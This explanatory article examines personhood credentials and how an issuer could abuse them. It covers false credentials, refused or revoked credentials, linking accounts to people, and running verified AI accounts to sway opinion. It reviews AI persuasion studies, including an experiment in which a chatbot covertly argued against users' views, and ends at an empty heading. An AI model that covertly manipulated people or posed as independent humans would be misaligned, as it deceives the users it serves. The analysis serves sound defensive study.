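# Personhood credentials and the issuer's power to influence opinion with AI

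## What a personhood credential is and what its issuer does

A personhood credential is a digital credential that lets someone prove to a website or app that they are a real person, and that they have not already received one from the same issuer, without revealing who they are. The issuer is the body that checks people and gives out the credentials. It might be a government, a company, a nonprofit or an international consortium. Websites and apps that accept the credentials are called services. Researchers and companies propose the credentials mainly as a defence against automated accounts that pose as people.

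The defence works only if services trust the issuer to verify who is a person. The issuer could therefore, in principle, vouch for accounts that have no person behind them, or refuse to vouch for people it doesn't want heard. How much this would help an issuer sway opinion depends a good deal on how the scheme works. The need for an issuer comes from an older problem in computer science.

### The Sybil attack

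In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many separate participants to gain influence. *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which John Douceur wrote at Microsoft Research, is the standard treatment of the problem. Douceur was thinking of peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers store files or run calculations for one another. Such a network protects a file by keeping copies on several machines, on the assumption that a hostile owner controls only a few of them. If one owner can register under fifty names, that owner may end up holding every copy.

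To tell whether two names belong to two different parties, a participant who has never met the others can ask a trusted agency, run its own tests, or rely on the word of participants it has already accepted. Douceur worked out what the last two methods can achieve without a trusted agency.

A participant can test newcomers by giving each one a hard computational puzzle with a deadline, to limit how many one machine can solve at once. An attacker with ρ times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can still pass as ρ participants. For example, if the weakest honest participant has an old laptop, an attacker with the power of 500 such laptops can get 500 names. Unless all newcomers take the test at the same time, the attacker can also reuse the same machine to pass under any number of new names.

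Vouching works no better. If participants accept any newcomer for whom q accepted names vouch, then q colluders can vouch for as many invented newcomers as they like. Even a lone attacker with a weak machine can get multiple names accepted if honest participants run their tests at different times, because the attacker can show a different name to each group of q honest participants. With 10,000 honest participants and q = 10, the attacker could get 1,000 names accepted.

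Without a central authority, one party can nearly always pose as many. Preventing this would require that participants have nearly equal resources, that everyone test everyone simultaneously, and that the number of participants who must vouch for an identity exceed the number of bad participants in the whole system. Douceur considered these conditions unrealistic for any large network.

Some systems that appear to work without an authority rely on a hidden one. Douceur's example is a storage network that identified machines partly by their internet addresses, so it relied on ICANN, the body that coordinates the allocation of those addresses. A change to the addressing system, proposed for unrelated privacy reasons, would have weakened the network's protection.

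Douceur's proofs concern computers. Unlike computers, people have bodies that can be in only one place at a time, and later defences rely on this. *Identity Amortization* (2026), a study of what fake identities cost, lists "pseudonym parties", gatherings that tie each identity to a physically present person. Idena, a blockchain network, has its members take a short test at the same hour. These schemes come closer to Douceur's simultaneity condition than any puzzle for machines could, but they still need an honest organiser or rules that the members cannot rig.

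*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* describes certification by a trusted authority as the only approach that could eliminate the attack completely, but adds that Douceur offers no method for ensuring that the authority gives each party exactly one identity. Douceur assumes that the authority is honest, so the proofs do not cover an authority that invents identities for its own use.

### The definition and its two requirements

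The now usual definition comes from *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024), a paper by 32 researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and various civil-society groups. Under this definition, the credential certifies that the issuer "believes" the holder is a real person who is enrolling with that issuer for the first time. "Believes" is the right word, because a service that accepts the credential relies on the issuer's belief without seeing the evidence for it.

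A personhood credential system must meet two requirements. One is a credential limit, meaning that the issuer gives each person at most one credential. The issuer therefore needs an effective check at enrolment, when it examines the person and gives them the credential. It also needs a way to limit the damage when credentials change hands later, such as a short expiry date or a repeat check. The limit applies per issuer, so a person who enrols with three issuers can hold three credentials. Adler and colleagues prefer having several issuers to having one for everyone, which they think would concentrate too much power.

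The other requirement is unlinkable pseudonymity. The holder has a stable pseudonym at each service and a different one at every other service, and nobody can connect them, even if the issuer and the services pool their records. The issuer stores as little as possible about the holder, and by default it learns nothing when the holder uses the credential. (This covers the credential only. Advertisers and data brokers can still follow the same person across the web through browser fingerprints and the like.)

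A personhood credential is a type of anonymous credential, an idea cryptographers first proposed in the 1980s. It differs from ordinary digital identity, such as Estonia's national ID card, which lets citizens sign contracts online and shows which cardholder is signing.

### Checking that nobody enrols twice

Adler and colleagues describe three ways for an issuer to check uniqueness, which an issuer can also combine.

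An issuer that relies on documents accepts a passport, birth certificate or tax number and records that someone has used it. The check is only as good as the document, and a passport is harder to obtain in quantity than a library card. Many passports have a chip with signed data that software can verify, whereas issuers often receive an American driving licence as a photograph, which AI tools can fake. Around 850 million people have no official identity document. A private issuer can also rely on state documents, but its credentials are then affected by whatever the state does with those documents. A state that issues both the documents and the credentials is checking documents it produced itself.

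An issuer that uses biometrics measures a person's iris, palm or fingerprint and compares it with those of everyone already enrolled. Nearly everyone has at least one of these to measure. However, outsiders can rarely confirm that proprietary measuring devices contain no back door, and the data is sensitive.

In a vouching system, the issuer starts with some people it trusts and admits others once enough members vouch for them. This works reasonably well for showing that a person exists, but poorly for showing that they have enrolled only once, because someone with two separate social circles may get a credential from each. Defences based on social networks look for clusters of accounts with few ties to the rest of the network, on the assumption that fake accounts have few real ties outside their own cluster.

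### From enrolment to a forum account

Suppose a state offers credentials to anyone with a tax number, and a resident named Ines wants one. The example below follows the general pattern that Adler and colleagues sketch, with details from Semaphore, an open-source protocol for anonymous proofs of membership.

Ines installs an app, which picks a long random number, her secret, and keeps it on her phone. The app puts the secret through a hash function, a calculation that turns any input into a short code and that nobody can feasibly run backwards. The resulting code is her commitment. At the enrolment office she shows her documents and hands over the commitment, but never the secret. The clerk looks up her tax number in a register of numbers already used, finds that it is new, marks it as used, and adds the commitment to the issuer's list of valid credentials. The issuer has no need to record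 which commitment came with which tax number. (It has to be careful with timestamps, since two logs that both show 10:14 would give the match away.)

A week later Ines signs up to a forum that allows one account per person. She has to convince the forum that her commitment is on the list without revealing which one is hers. Her app uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. The statement here is "I know the secret behind one of the commitments on this list, and I computed this code from the same secret."

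The code is the nullifier. In Semaphore it is the hash of the user's secret together with a value called the scope, which for a forum account would be the forum's name:

nullifier = H(forum name, secret)

The issuer's software hashes the commitments on the list in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one value remains, the root. To show that her commitment belongs under that root, her app needs one neighbouring value for each level of the tree, about 25 for a list of 17 million people. According to Semaphore's documentation, the proof covers the calculations from the secret to the commitment, from the commitment to the root, and from the secret and the scope to the nullifier. Her app sends the forum the root, the scope, the nullifier and the proof, but not the list. The secret and the path through the tree stay on her phone.

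The forum's software checks that the root is the issuer's, that the proof is valid, and that the nullifier is not already in its table. All three hold, so it opens an account for Ines and stores the nullifier.

Now she tries to open a second account with a new email address, phone number and internet connection. The forum's name and her secret are the same as before, so the hash is the same, and the forum's software finds the nullifier in its table and rejects her. She cannot make up a different nullifier, because the proof would fail unless the nullifier came from the secret behind a listed commitment. If the forum bans her, it keeps the nullifier, so she cannot come back under another name. A forum could instead allow three accounts per credential. A dating site has a different scope, so her nullifier there is different, and comparing the two sites' tables would not show that they have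 a member in common.

Whether a holder can be tracked depends on who knows the secret used to compute their nullifiers. *zk-X509* (2026), a proposal for building anonymous credentials on existing digital certificates, illustrates the risk. Banks and government portals routinely hold a certificate's public key, so if the app computed nullifiers from that key, they could compute them too and track the holder across registrations. An issuer that generates its holders' secrets could do the same, so the step to check in any proposal is the one that creates the secret. In *BioBind* (2026), which combines a biometric check with this kind of proof, the holder chooses the secret before the issuer issues anything.

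*BioBind* also states that one person has at most one nullifier per application only if the uniqueness check at enrolment holds. The mathematics guarantees that each entry on the list yields one account, but not that each entry belongs to a person. If an official generates a secret and adds its commitment to the list, the forum's checks give the same results as they did for Ines. This produces a false credential, which is technically valid but created for no real person. Larkin and DiResta (2026) point out more generally in *A Landscape Survey of Private Digital Credentials* that zero-knowledge proofs reduce needless disclosure but don't remove the need to trust whoever issues the credential.

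The scheme limits the number of accounts, but the credential doesn't show that a person is writing the posts. Ines could hand her verified account to an AI system the day after signing up, and Adler and colleagues concede that a service might struggle to notice.

### Why people want such a system

The case for personhood credentials depends on that number. Adler and colleagues pointed to two trends in 2024. First, AI systems were becoming hard to tell from people online. They could write posts that described personal experience, produce faces and voices, solve the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out, and browse like ordinary users. Second, these systems were becoming cheap, and freely downloadable models let people use them without any AI company being able to monitor them. Earlier deception campaigns had to pay staff to run their accounts, which limited the campaigns' size and quality.

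Fake participation did damage even with crude tools. Adler and colleagues cite the 2017 American consultation on net neutrality, to which bots submitted nearly 18 million comments. Larkin and DiResta report that people have more recently used floods of AI-generated comments, some in the tens of thousands, to sway local government decisions.

Existing defences each have a weakness. Phone numbers and email addresses are too easy to collect in bulk, virtual cards get round credit-card checks, and a selfie with an identity document is intrusive and can be forged. Detectors of AI-generated text or images miss networks of automated accounts that repost what real people wrote. Against such a network, or an AI swarm whose members coordinate, it helps to know how many people are behind the accounts, regardless of who wrote the posts. Personhood credentials try to provide this information by relying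 on two things that AI systems could not do in 2024: appear in person and forge sound cryptography.

The argument has since spread from accounts to AI agents, programs that act online on someone's behalf. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists proof of personhood as a foundational control, with at most one root credential per human principal, so that one operator cannot make many agents appear to represent many people.

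Use of personhood credentials is modest at the end of 2026. Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026) reports that World, whose credential depends on an iris scan, had about 17.9 million sign-ups in April by its own count, including roughly 1.1 million in North America. The other uniqueness-based systems that Larkin and DiResta surveyed had a million verified people or fewer. In October, World announced that the video-call service Zoom and several financial firms, including Bain Capital, were adopting its check (Nusca, *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, 2026).

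### Influence power and three questions about it

An issuer has influence power if it can make automated accounts count as independent people, or decide whose accounts count. This definition deliberately excludes a government putting ministers on television or a company buying advertisements, because the audience knows roughly who is talking. Influence power works through accounts that seem to belong to unconnected members of the public.

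Each service decides how much a credential counts. Adler and colleagues suggest that a site could label verified accounts, boost them, or let users hide all others. On a site that does none of these things, a false credential gives its holder very little advantage. Where unverified accounts are almost invisible, a false credential lets its holder be heard, and a person whom the issuer turns away goes almost unheard.

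An issuer that can add entries to the list on its own authority can run accounts that others cannot. If it can only post under its own name, hire people to post, or pay holders for the use of their credentials, the scheme gives it no advantage, because a rival with the same money and AI models can do the same.

An outsider who wants a thousand verified accounts on Ines's forum must find a thousand people willing to give up their credentials. Adler and colleagues expect the one-per-person limit to make this expensive, because supply is small and each holder has only one to sell. An issuer that can write its own entries needs only a thousand random numbers. Its exemption from the limit becomes more valuable as the scheme gets better at stopping everyone else from getting extra accounts.

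*Would anyone find out?* The privacy that stops the issuer from following Ines to the forum also stops an investigator from tracing a suspicious forum account back to an entry on the list. Outsiders can examine how the accounts behave, but they can compare the number of entries with the number of people who enrolled only in designs where the list is public.

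## The ways an issuer could use the system to influence opinion

Adler and colleagues, who argue for personhood credentials, warn that a credential system may concentrate power in a few institutions, especially the issuers but also the large services. They consider this most serious where the issuer is not an elected government with checks on its power, or where influential services face little regulation. They also list the issuer among the parties that might attack the system. It may know of weaknesses that outsiders do not, and could exploit them to issue fraudulent credentials for its own ends. An honest issuer can also become less trustworthy over time, for example when its staff changes.

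An issuer that wanted to sway opinion would have five powers. It could create credentials for people who do not exist, turn real people away, work out who is behind an account, decide which services and AI agents may use the credential, and help reduce the weight given to people without one. Some of these would be much easier for an outsider to notice than others.

### Creating false credentials

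In the scheme that Ines joined, the issuer creates a false credential by adding an entry to the list. A script can do this, sign up for a forum and hand the account to an AI system. Like any operator of fake accounts, the issuer still needs resources such as AI models to write the posts and enough internet addresses that the accounts don't all seem to come from the same place.

Some schemes have no list. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) proposes one built on the digital identity wallets that EU member states must offer their residents. The wallet shows its state-issued identity data to an issuer, which signs a limited number of tokens, and the person's browser uses one token at each site it visits. The issuer signs the tokens without seeing them, a method called a blind signature, so it cannot recognise them later. This issuer needs only its signing key to cheat. Porcelli points out that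 it could sign tokens without checking anybody, or sign more than the quota allows. Every site that accepts the issuer would then admit machines until the issuer's key was removed from the list of accepted issuers.

In a biometric scheme, the power may lie with whoever builds the scanner. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, made this argument about World in *What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* (2023). World's scanner, the Orb, photographs a person's irises, checks that the person is real, and signs a message approving a code derived from the scan. The system then compares the code with those of everyone already enrolled. Outsiders cannot verify that an Orb has no back door, so World's foundation could add one and create as many fake people as it liked, even if all the software were perfect. The comparison would not catch them, because codes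 from invented irises would not match any already enrolled.

Fortune (2023) reported that Tools for Humanity was then the only manufacturer of Orbs, and that World's leaders said they wanted it to become one of many. More manufacturers would end the monopoly but add points where the system can fail. Buterin notes that a single malicious or hacked manufacturer could generate unlimited fake iris codes and obtain a credential for each.

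Identity documents have the same weakness. In *Does digital ID have risks even if it's ZK-wrapped?* (2025), Buterin considers schemes that let people prove, with a zero-knowledge proof, that they hold a valid passport. Hackers could break into a passport issuer, or a hostile government's intelligence agency could print millions of fake identities, perhaps to manipulate informal online elections. The proof would not expose the fakes, because it shows only that a passport is valid, and these passports would be valid. The Institute for National Strategic Studies, part of the US National Defense University, similarly warns that an adversary might falsify World's credentials to run "bot armies" that pose as humans in public debate.

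A government could also take over the credentials of real people. To enrol with World in 2023, a person looked into the Orb while showing it a code from their own phone. Buterin's 2023 essay describes a government that makes citizens show the government's code instead, or hides scanners at passport control, and so gains access to millions of credentials. These are harder to detect by counting than false credentials, because each one corresponds to a real person who was scanned.

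The victims might find out when they tried to enrol for themselves. Buterin suggests letting people cancel the earlier credential by registering again, but a government can block this by banning independent scanners. He doubts that anyone can prevent such coercion outright, but designers can make it harder to hide, such as by requiring each person to speak a set phrase when enrolling.

### Ten thousand credentials, thirty thousand accounts

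Suppose an issuer adds 10,000 false commitments to a list of 17 million genuine ones. Three services accept its credentials: a forum, a video site and a newspaper's comment section. Each allows one account per credential. The issuer's script takes the first invented secret, s₁, and computes three nullifiers:

H(forum, s₁)   H(video site, s₁)   H(newspaper, s₁)

The script opens an account with each code and moves on to the next secret. After 10,000 rounds the issuer has 30,000 accounts, 10,000 on each service, all of which passed the same checks as Ines.

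If the three services pool their tables, they find 30,000 different codes. Only the issuer has the secrets needed to work out which three codes belong together, so the services cannot tell whether they are looking at 10,000 people who each joined all three services or 30,000 people who each joined one. The issuer's list doesn't help either, because genuine and false commitments both look like random numbers. The false entries make up less than 0.06% of the list, and an issuer that spread them over a year would add about 27 a day.

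With ordinary digital identity, an investigator could expose invented people quickly. If each account carried a citizen number, the investigator could pick fifty accounts at random and look for a birth record, a tax history or a person who answers the door. A few accounts with none of these would be enough to reveal the scheme. The same search would also link Ines's forum account to her home. Investigators can't limit the search to invented people, because they don't yet know which people are invented. A credential system could let a court or committee unmask suspicious accounts, but whoever controlled the committee could then unmask Ines too.

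So the privacy that protects holders also hides false credentials, but designers can give up some of it to make false credentials easier to detect. Buterin proposed in 2023 that credentials from different Orb manufacturers, and ideally from different Orbs, should be distinguishable. The holder's device would store this information privately and prove it when asked. Services could then cut off every credential from a suspect machine, including those already in use. But a holder who has to name the machine is no longer hidden among everyone enrolled, only among the people it scanned, who might number 4,000. Porcelli reports a milder version of this leak, in which a token shows which issuer signed it and therefore, where issuers are national, the holder's country.

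Other designers have tried to make false credentials harder to create. *Privacy-Preserving Authentication* (2025) describes threshold issuance, in which several issuers each hold a share of one signing key and a set number of them must cooperate to produce any credential. A single rogue issuer therefore can't create a false credential alone, but enough issuers acting together still could.

*BioBind* ties the duplicate check, the new entry in the biometric database and the credential to a single scan, so an issuer could not add a credential without a scan. It assumes that a trustworthy device captures the scan, which again raises Buterin's question of who builds the device. World's white paper, as reproduced by World DAO, suggests publishing data about each Orb's activity so that outsiders can spot odd patterns and compare recorded verifications with the people who turned up. All three proposals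 apply before anyone uses the credential, so they do not affect the holder's pseudonyms.

### Refusing and revoking credentials

An issuer has to know something about people to enrol them, and it could use that information to discriminate. It could falsely claim that an applicant's tax number has already been used or that a technical fault prevents enrolment, or it could keep its scanners out of a region. Adler and colleagues warn that hostile governments might suppress credible dissent by limiting access to credentials, either across the country or only for certain groups. If a scheme depends on proprietary hardware, a government may be able to limit access without being the issuer, by controlling the hardware inside its borders.

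The issuer can also turn a holder away later, at any renewal or repeat check. In Porcelli's design, the state can revoke a person's identity data, and the person's next request for tokens then fails. Tokens they already hold keep working until the issuer's current key expires. A shorter-lived key therefore invalidates a dishonest issuer's tokens sooner, but it also locks out a revoked person sooner. Porcelli's ideal version, which has no issuer, still leaves the state this power because the proof depends on a state document.

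Unlinkable pseudonymity gives partial protection here. An official who dislikes an anonymous post cannot find out which credential to cancel, but can still refuse a credential to someone the authorities already know, such as a protest organiser, without knowing anything about that person's accounts.

Whether the issuer can cancel a credential before it expires depends on its records. The issuer in Ines's scheme kept no note of which commitment came with which tax number, so it cannot identify her entry and would have to wait for her to renew. An issuer that keeps such a note, perhaps to help people who lose their phones, could remove her at any time. The IPTF, a task force within the Ethereum project, lists as a design requirement that compromised credentials can be revoked without re-identifying their holders.

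Refusing credentials to real people is easier to notice than issuing them to invented people, because everyone who is refused knows about it. A single applicant would struggle to show that the refusal was deliberate rather than an error, but several thousand members of one trade union could compare their cases.

Designers disagree about whether governments should have this power. In a 2025 thread on a mailing list of the World Wide Web Consortium, the web's main standards body, Daniel Hardman argued that governments should not decide who the rest of the world believes is human. He would accept a process that a government designs and runs if a named person signs each credential, as a judge signs an adoption decree. A tribal elder could then sign credentials on equal terms. Another participant, Tim Bouma, wanted a protocol that gave issuers no privileged role.

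In messages reproduced by Wilton (2025), Manu Sporny, a co-author of the Adler paper, agreed that governments should not be the only source but expected them to be a main one for some time. In an earlier message forwarded by Herman (2025), he argued that credentials don't work without issuers that people already trust. With Hardman's named signers, people could also identify who signed each false credential, but only if the proof reveals the signer, which again makes it easier to narrow down who the holder is.

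### Linking accounts to people

If an issuer knew who was behind each account, it could tailor persuasion to that person or frighten them into silence. Unlinkable pseudonymity is designed to keep the issuer from learning who is behind an account, so the issuer would have to get around the cryptography.

Porcelli describes two ways an issuer could use the token design to identify people. The issuer sees when each person collects tokens, though not where they use them. If Ines collects hers at 9:00 and a site cooperating with the issuer sees a new visitor at 9:01, the two can guess that the visitor is Ines. Her browser can avoid this by collecting tokens well before it needs them. An issuer could also sign each person's tokens with a different key, so that the key identifies the person. The browser prevents this by accepting only the key in the public list. Both defences depend on the holder's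 software, so it matters who writes it. Even if every defence works, a state that runs the issuer learns which people hold tokens.

Other ways to identify people do not rely on the credential. Adler and colleagues note that a government may compel services to hand over their records. Services log internet addresses, and Buterin wrote in a 2025 essay that AI tools can match accounts by word choice, topics and posting times. Identifying one person among everyone alive takes about 33 bits of information, or 33 yes-or-no answers, because 2³³ is about 8.6 billion. Among 17 million residents, about 24 bits are enough.

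The simplest method is to make people reveal the secret themselves. Buterin notes that the United States had begun requiring visa applicants to make their social media accounts public, and that employers could make similar demands. In Ines's scheme, anyone with her secret can compute her nullifier for every service and look up all her accounts. Software could require the service's cooperation to compute each nullifier, which would stop a holder from proving everything alone, but the service would then always have to be online.

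Buterin thinks the one-per-person limit makes coercion worse. Today a person can have perhaps five Google accounts, one under their own name and others for things they would rather keep separate. If each service allows only one account per credential, all of a person's activity on a service is tied to one account, and whoever identifies that account can see all of that activity. Adler and colleagues stress that perceived anonymity matters as well as actual anonymity. An issuer might therefore discourage criticism by hinting that it can trace accounts, even if it can't.

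Buterin's preferred remedy is "pluralistic" identity, in which no single type of credential dominates and people can get additional identities at a rising cost. In his example of voting on a platform, someone with ten times the resources has ten times the votes and ten times as much to gain from each, so they gain a hundred times as much in total. If N identities bring N² power, Buterin argues, they should cost N². If the first cost one euro's worth of effort, 10,000 would cost 100 million euros' worth. An issuer that creates identities for itself pays almost nothing for them, so the rule restrains it only if services also ask for evidence from sources the issuer does not control.

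Later proposals develop this idea. IPTF, an Ethereum task force, observes in its work on plural identity that strong evidence such as a passport requires a cooperative government, while weak evidence such as an email address is easy to forge in bulk. It suggests combining the two. In *ZK Won't Save Us*, McMullen agrees with Buterin that encryption cannot fix coercion that comes from a rigid single identity. McMullen runs an identity company and so has a commercial interest in the question.

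### Choosing the services and the AI agents

An issuer may be able to choose which services can use its credentials. Adler and colleagues warn that it might choose for private reasons rather than for the good of users, and give the example of India's Aadhaar identity system, where private companies must apply to the government before they can identify people by their Aadhaar number. An issuer could approve a video site that supports it and delay approval for a forum that criticizes it. The forum would then have to tolerate bots or demand passport scans, and would lose members either way.

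Whether an issuer has this power depends on how services check the credential. In Ines's scheme, anyone who has the published root can verify a proof, so a forum needs no permission to do so. But a site that wants to request data directly from an EU wallet must register, under rules that apply from 24 December 2026. Porcelli avoids this by having only the issuer register, while sites check its tokens. That moves the decision to whoever maintains the list of accepted issuers, and Porcelli treats who should maintain it as an open problem.

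Unlinkable pseudonymity doesn't affect an issuer's power to reject services, because it hides people, not services. But a rejected service would notice immediately and could complain publicly.

Services that accept a credential also affect how much power its issuer has. Axios reports that World offers three levels of verification (a selfie, a government document or an iris scan) and lets each company that uses it decide which to require. A forum that accepts selfies lets in more people, and probably more fake accounts made by outsiders. The issuer's ability to create accounts then gives it less of an advantage, because others can do something similar.

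An issuer's choice of which AI agents can carry a credential may come to matter more than its choice of websites. Adler and colleagues suggest that a credential could show that an AI assistant acts for a real person without revealing which one. They expect agents without this backing to look suspicious, citing a result from economics. If the owners of trustworthy agents have good reason to prove it, the agents left without proof are increasingly the untrustworthy ones, and people learn to distrust them. The issuer could therefore make a rival's assistant look untrustworthy without criticizing it, while the assistants it approved went on recommending articles and replying to posts with the credibility of acting for a real person.

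Porcelli's design prevents both the site and the issuer from favouring one assistant over another, because a program that spends a person's token looks the same to them as the person does. Openly automated visitors, such as search engines' crawlers, identify themselves through a separate system, and each site decides whether to let them in. The design's drawback is that a site cannot offer a space for people only, because it cannot tell when someone has given their token to a program.

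### Lowering the standing of everyone else

An issuer gains influence whenever services treat its credential as a mark of credibility. Adler and colleagues warn that readers may discount what people write if they choose not to verify themselves, or even call it disinformation, and may find a doubtful statement more credible because a verified account made it.

The issuer cannot make services favour verified accounts by itself. It has to persuade them to use the credential, though a state could require them to. Each service that favours verified accounts gives more weight to the issuer's power to create or refuse credentials. The policy is public, but it looks like ordinary protection against bots, so the issuer's part in it is easy to miss. Unlinkable pseudonymity does not help people who have no credential.

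People do not automatically respect a badge. Buterin's 2025 essay recalls that when Twitter began selling its checkmark for $8 a month, the price was too low to seriously limit abuse, and users now largely ignore the mark. A personhood credential should hold its value better if it is hard to get more than one. But a badge that the issuer gives to thousands of its own accounts could also lose its value if people found out. The economists' argument about silence works only if trustworthy people can easily prove themselves, and someone without a passport or a suitable phone may stay unverified despite having nothing to hide.

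Buterin thinks the greatest danger is a single type of credential approaching 100% of the market, because services could then accept only that type. When several types compete, someone rejected by one issuer can try another.

### An account is not an audience

A false credential only gets the issuer an account. The account starts with no followers, and people may ignore its posts. This is a fair objection to the more alarming claims about what an issuer could do, at least when it has a single account. Adler and colleagues argue similarly that if a person lets an AI system run one verified account, the system can post falsehoods, but they are unlikely to spread far without other, seemingly independent accounts to amplify them.

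An issuer with 10,000 false credentials can use them to run accounts that follow one another, like each other's posts early and reply to them. A service that ranks posts by activity may then show those posts to real users. False accounts can also make up a larger share of a forum than of all credentials. If 10,000 of a forum's 200,000 verified accounts are false, that is one in twenty, although only about one in 1,700 credentials is false.

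Coordinated accounts leave traces unrelated to cryptography, which a service can look for whether or not the accounts are verified. They may sign up in bursts, post at all hours or share internet addresses. The AI tools that weaken Ines's pseudonymity by matching her writing across sites can also help investigators match the issuer's accounts to one another. Detection is not certain, because the issuer can use AI to vary the accounts' style and timing, but it has to do this convincingly for all of them.

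A service's options afterwards depend on the scheme. With nullifiers, it can ban each account and permanently block the credential behind it, but the issuer can create another credential, which an outsider who rents credentials cannot do. With Porcelli's tokens, a site cannot recognise a visitor in a new session, so it cannot refuse them even for the rest of the key's lifetime. It also cannot usefully report an abuser to an honest issuer, because the site doesn't know who the abuser is and the issuer doesn't know who visited.

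Finding the accounts would not show who made them. A service cannot tell a false credential from a rented one, so an issuer under suspicion could plausibly say that people had sold theirs. Buterin wrote in 2023 that hiring low-paid workers to enrol was so cheap that attackers had little reason to use deepfakes, and that many people would scan their eyes for $30.

If a service concludes that the issuer is to blame, its bluntest response is to stop accepting the issuer's credentials. In the example above, that would remove 10,000 fake people but also lock out 17 million real ones. Most services would want strong evidence first. They could act on weaker evidence if each credential were marked with the scanner or batch it came from.

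The objection also assumes that services keep monitoring verified accounts. A platform might relax its checks on them because each one supposedly has a person behind it. That would help a dishonest issuer, so anyone judging a scheme should ask the services that accept it whether they monitor verified accounts as closely as other accounts.

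## Whether many verified AI accounts would change minds

An issuer that has created thousands of verified accounts still has to change people's minds. It could argue with them one at a time, using an AI system that adapts to each person's replies. Or it could build a synthetic consensus, in which coordinated accounts give the false impression that many independent people agree.

Arguing with people one at a time rarely requires proof of personhood. A company that wants its chatbot to argue for a policy can change the chatbot's instructions, just as a party can buy advertisements and a state can use its broadcaster. But comment sections, petitions, polls, online votes and trending lists count people, and each false credential adds one to the count. *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024) lists newer tools that also depend on identifying authentic users, including bridging systems,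 which promote posts that people on opposing sides approve of. An issuer with accounts on both sides could use them to approve the posts it wanted promoted.

Verified AI accounts can sometimes have influence by inflating a count, even if they persuade no one. A council may act on a petition because it has 10,000 signatures, and a newspaper may report an online poll as public opinion.

The issuer can also combine the two methods. One of its accounts could pose as another forum member, send Ines a private message and argue with her there. The credential would help start the conversation and hide who was behind it, and the AI would do the persuading.

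### Persuasion in conversation

The largest experiments on AI persuasion appeared in late 2025. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 adults in the UK discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a statement before and after, on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people by 8.3 points on average, and models told to supply facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. In a follow-up with people who had talked to GPT-4o, about 40% of the effect remained after a month.

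Conversation was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message with one model and 52% more persuasive with another, or about 10 points compared with about 7. A post in a comment section is more like the message, and forum members, unlike paid participants, can skip it.

Personal information added only 0.43 points to the models' persuasiveness on average. Some models received the person's stated views, and the researchers trained others on details such as age and party. An issuer that worked out who was behind each account would therefore become little more persuasive.

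An issuer has no special advantage in persuasive skill either. Hackenburg's team raised the persuasive effect of a small, freely downloadable model from about 6 points to about 9, which matched a much larger commercial model. Any rival could do the same. The most persuasive setups also produced the most false information. The team estimated that a model combining every useful technique would move people by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its factual claims would be inaccurate. Other members can correct such claims in a public thread but can't see them in a private chat.

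Lin and colleagues tested AI persuasion about candidates in a study that *Nature* published in December 2025. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that more than 2,000 Americans talked to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a rating scale, which doesn't mean that 3.9% of them changed their vote. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that, in three countries, chatbots moved potential voters towards the candidate they liked less.

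Changing a survey answer has no consequences for the participant, so a later experiment measured what people did. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) recruited 14,779 UK adults and had AI models urge them to sign one of eight real petitions, on causes such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website and enter their real name and email address. Conversations of about seven minutes raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other.

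The instructions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Further analysis suggested that the AI changed attitudes mainly among people who had not supported the cause, but got signatures mainly from people who already supported it.

With an effect of 19.7 percentage points, a campaign would need about 51,000 conversations to gain 10,000 signatures, which would take nearly 6,000 hours of other people's time. An issuer with 10,000 false credentials could instead sign 10,000 times itself, if the petition site accepted them.

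### When nobody pays people to listen

Participants in these experiments were paid to sit through the argument. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built a chatbot platform and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot throughout. A third used the ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

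Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread). The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. The researchers estimate that if the question had been a ballot proposal, the covert arguments would have shifted 1% of the vote and the open conversation 21%.

Part of the reason is that the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the subject. But even people who did hear the chatbot's arguments moved by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, and those whose conversations offered more openings for the subject were no more persuaded than others. The covert mentions were also short, typically 54 words compared with 212 in the open conversation.

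The comparison somewhat favours the open conversation because the researchers measured its effect immediately, while some of the covert arguments were weeks old. Among people whose last chance for the subject to come up was within a day of the final survey, the covert effect was 0.099, less than a third of the open conversation's 0.36.

Verified accounts would avoid one of these limits, because they can start a thread without waiting for Ines to raise the subject. But she can scroll past it, and Velez and colleagues cite research showing that many people avoid political content when they can.

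Verified accounts might also be harder to catch than a biased chatbot. Participants in the covert group rated their chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues add that auditors could send a chatbot the same prompts over time and check whether its answers had become more political. Auditors can't test forum accounts this way, because the accounts don't have to answer their questions.

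People are also harder to persuade when they suspect a motive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of misconceptions about economics when they believed it was politically biased. An issuer with a known political interest therefore has a reason to speak through accounts that seem to belong to unconnected people.

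### What apparent agreement adds

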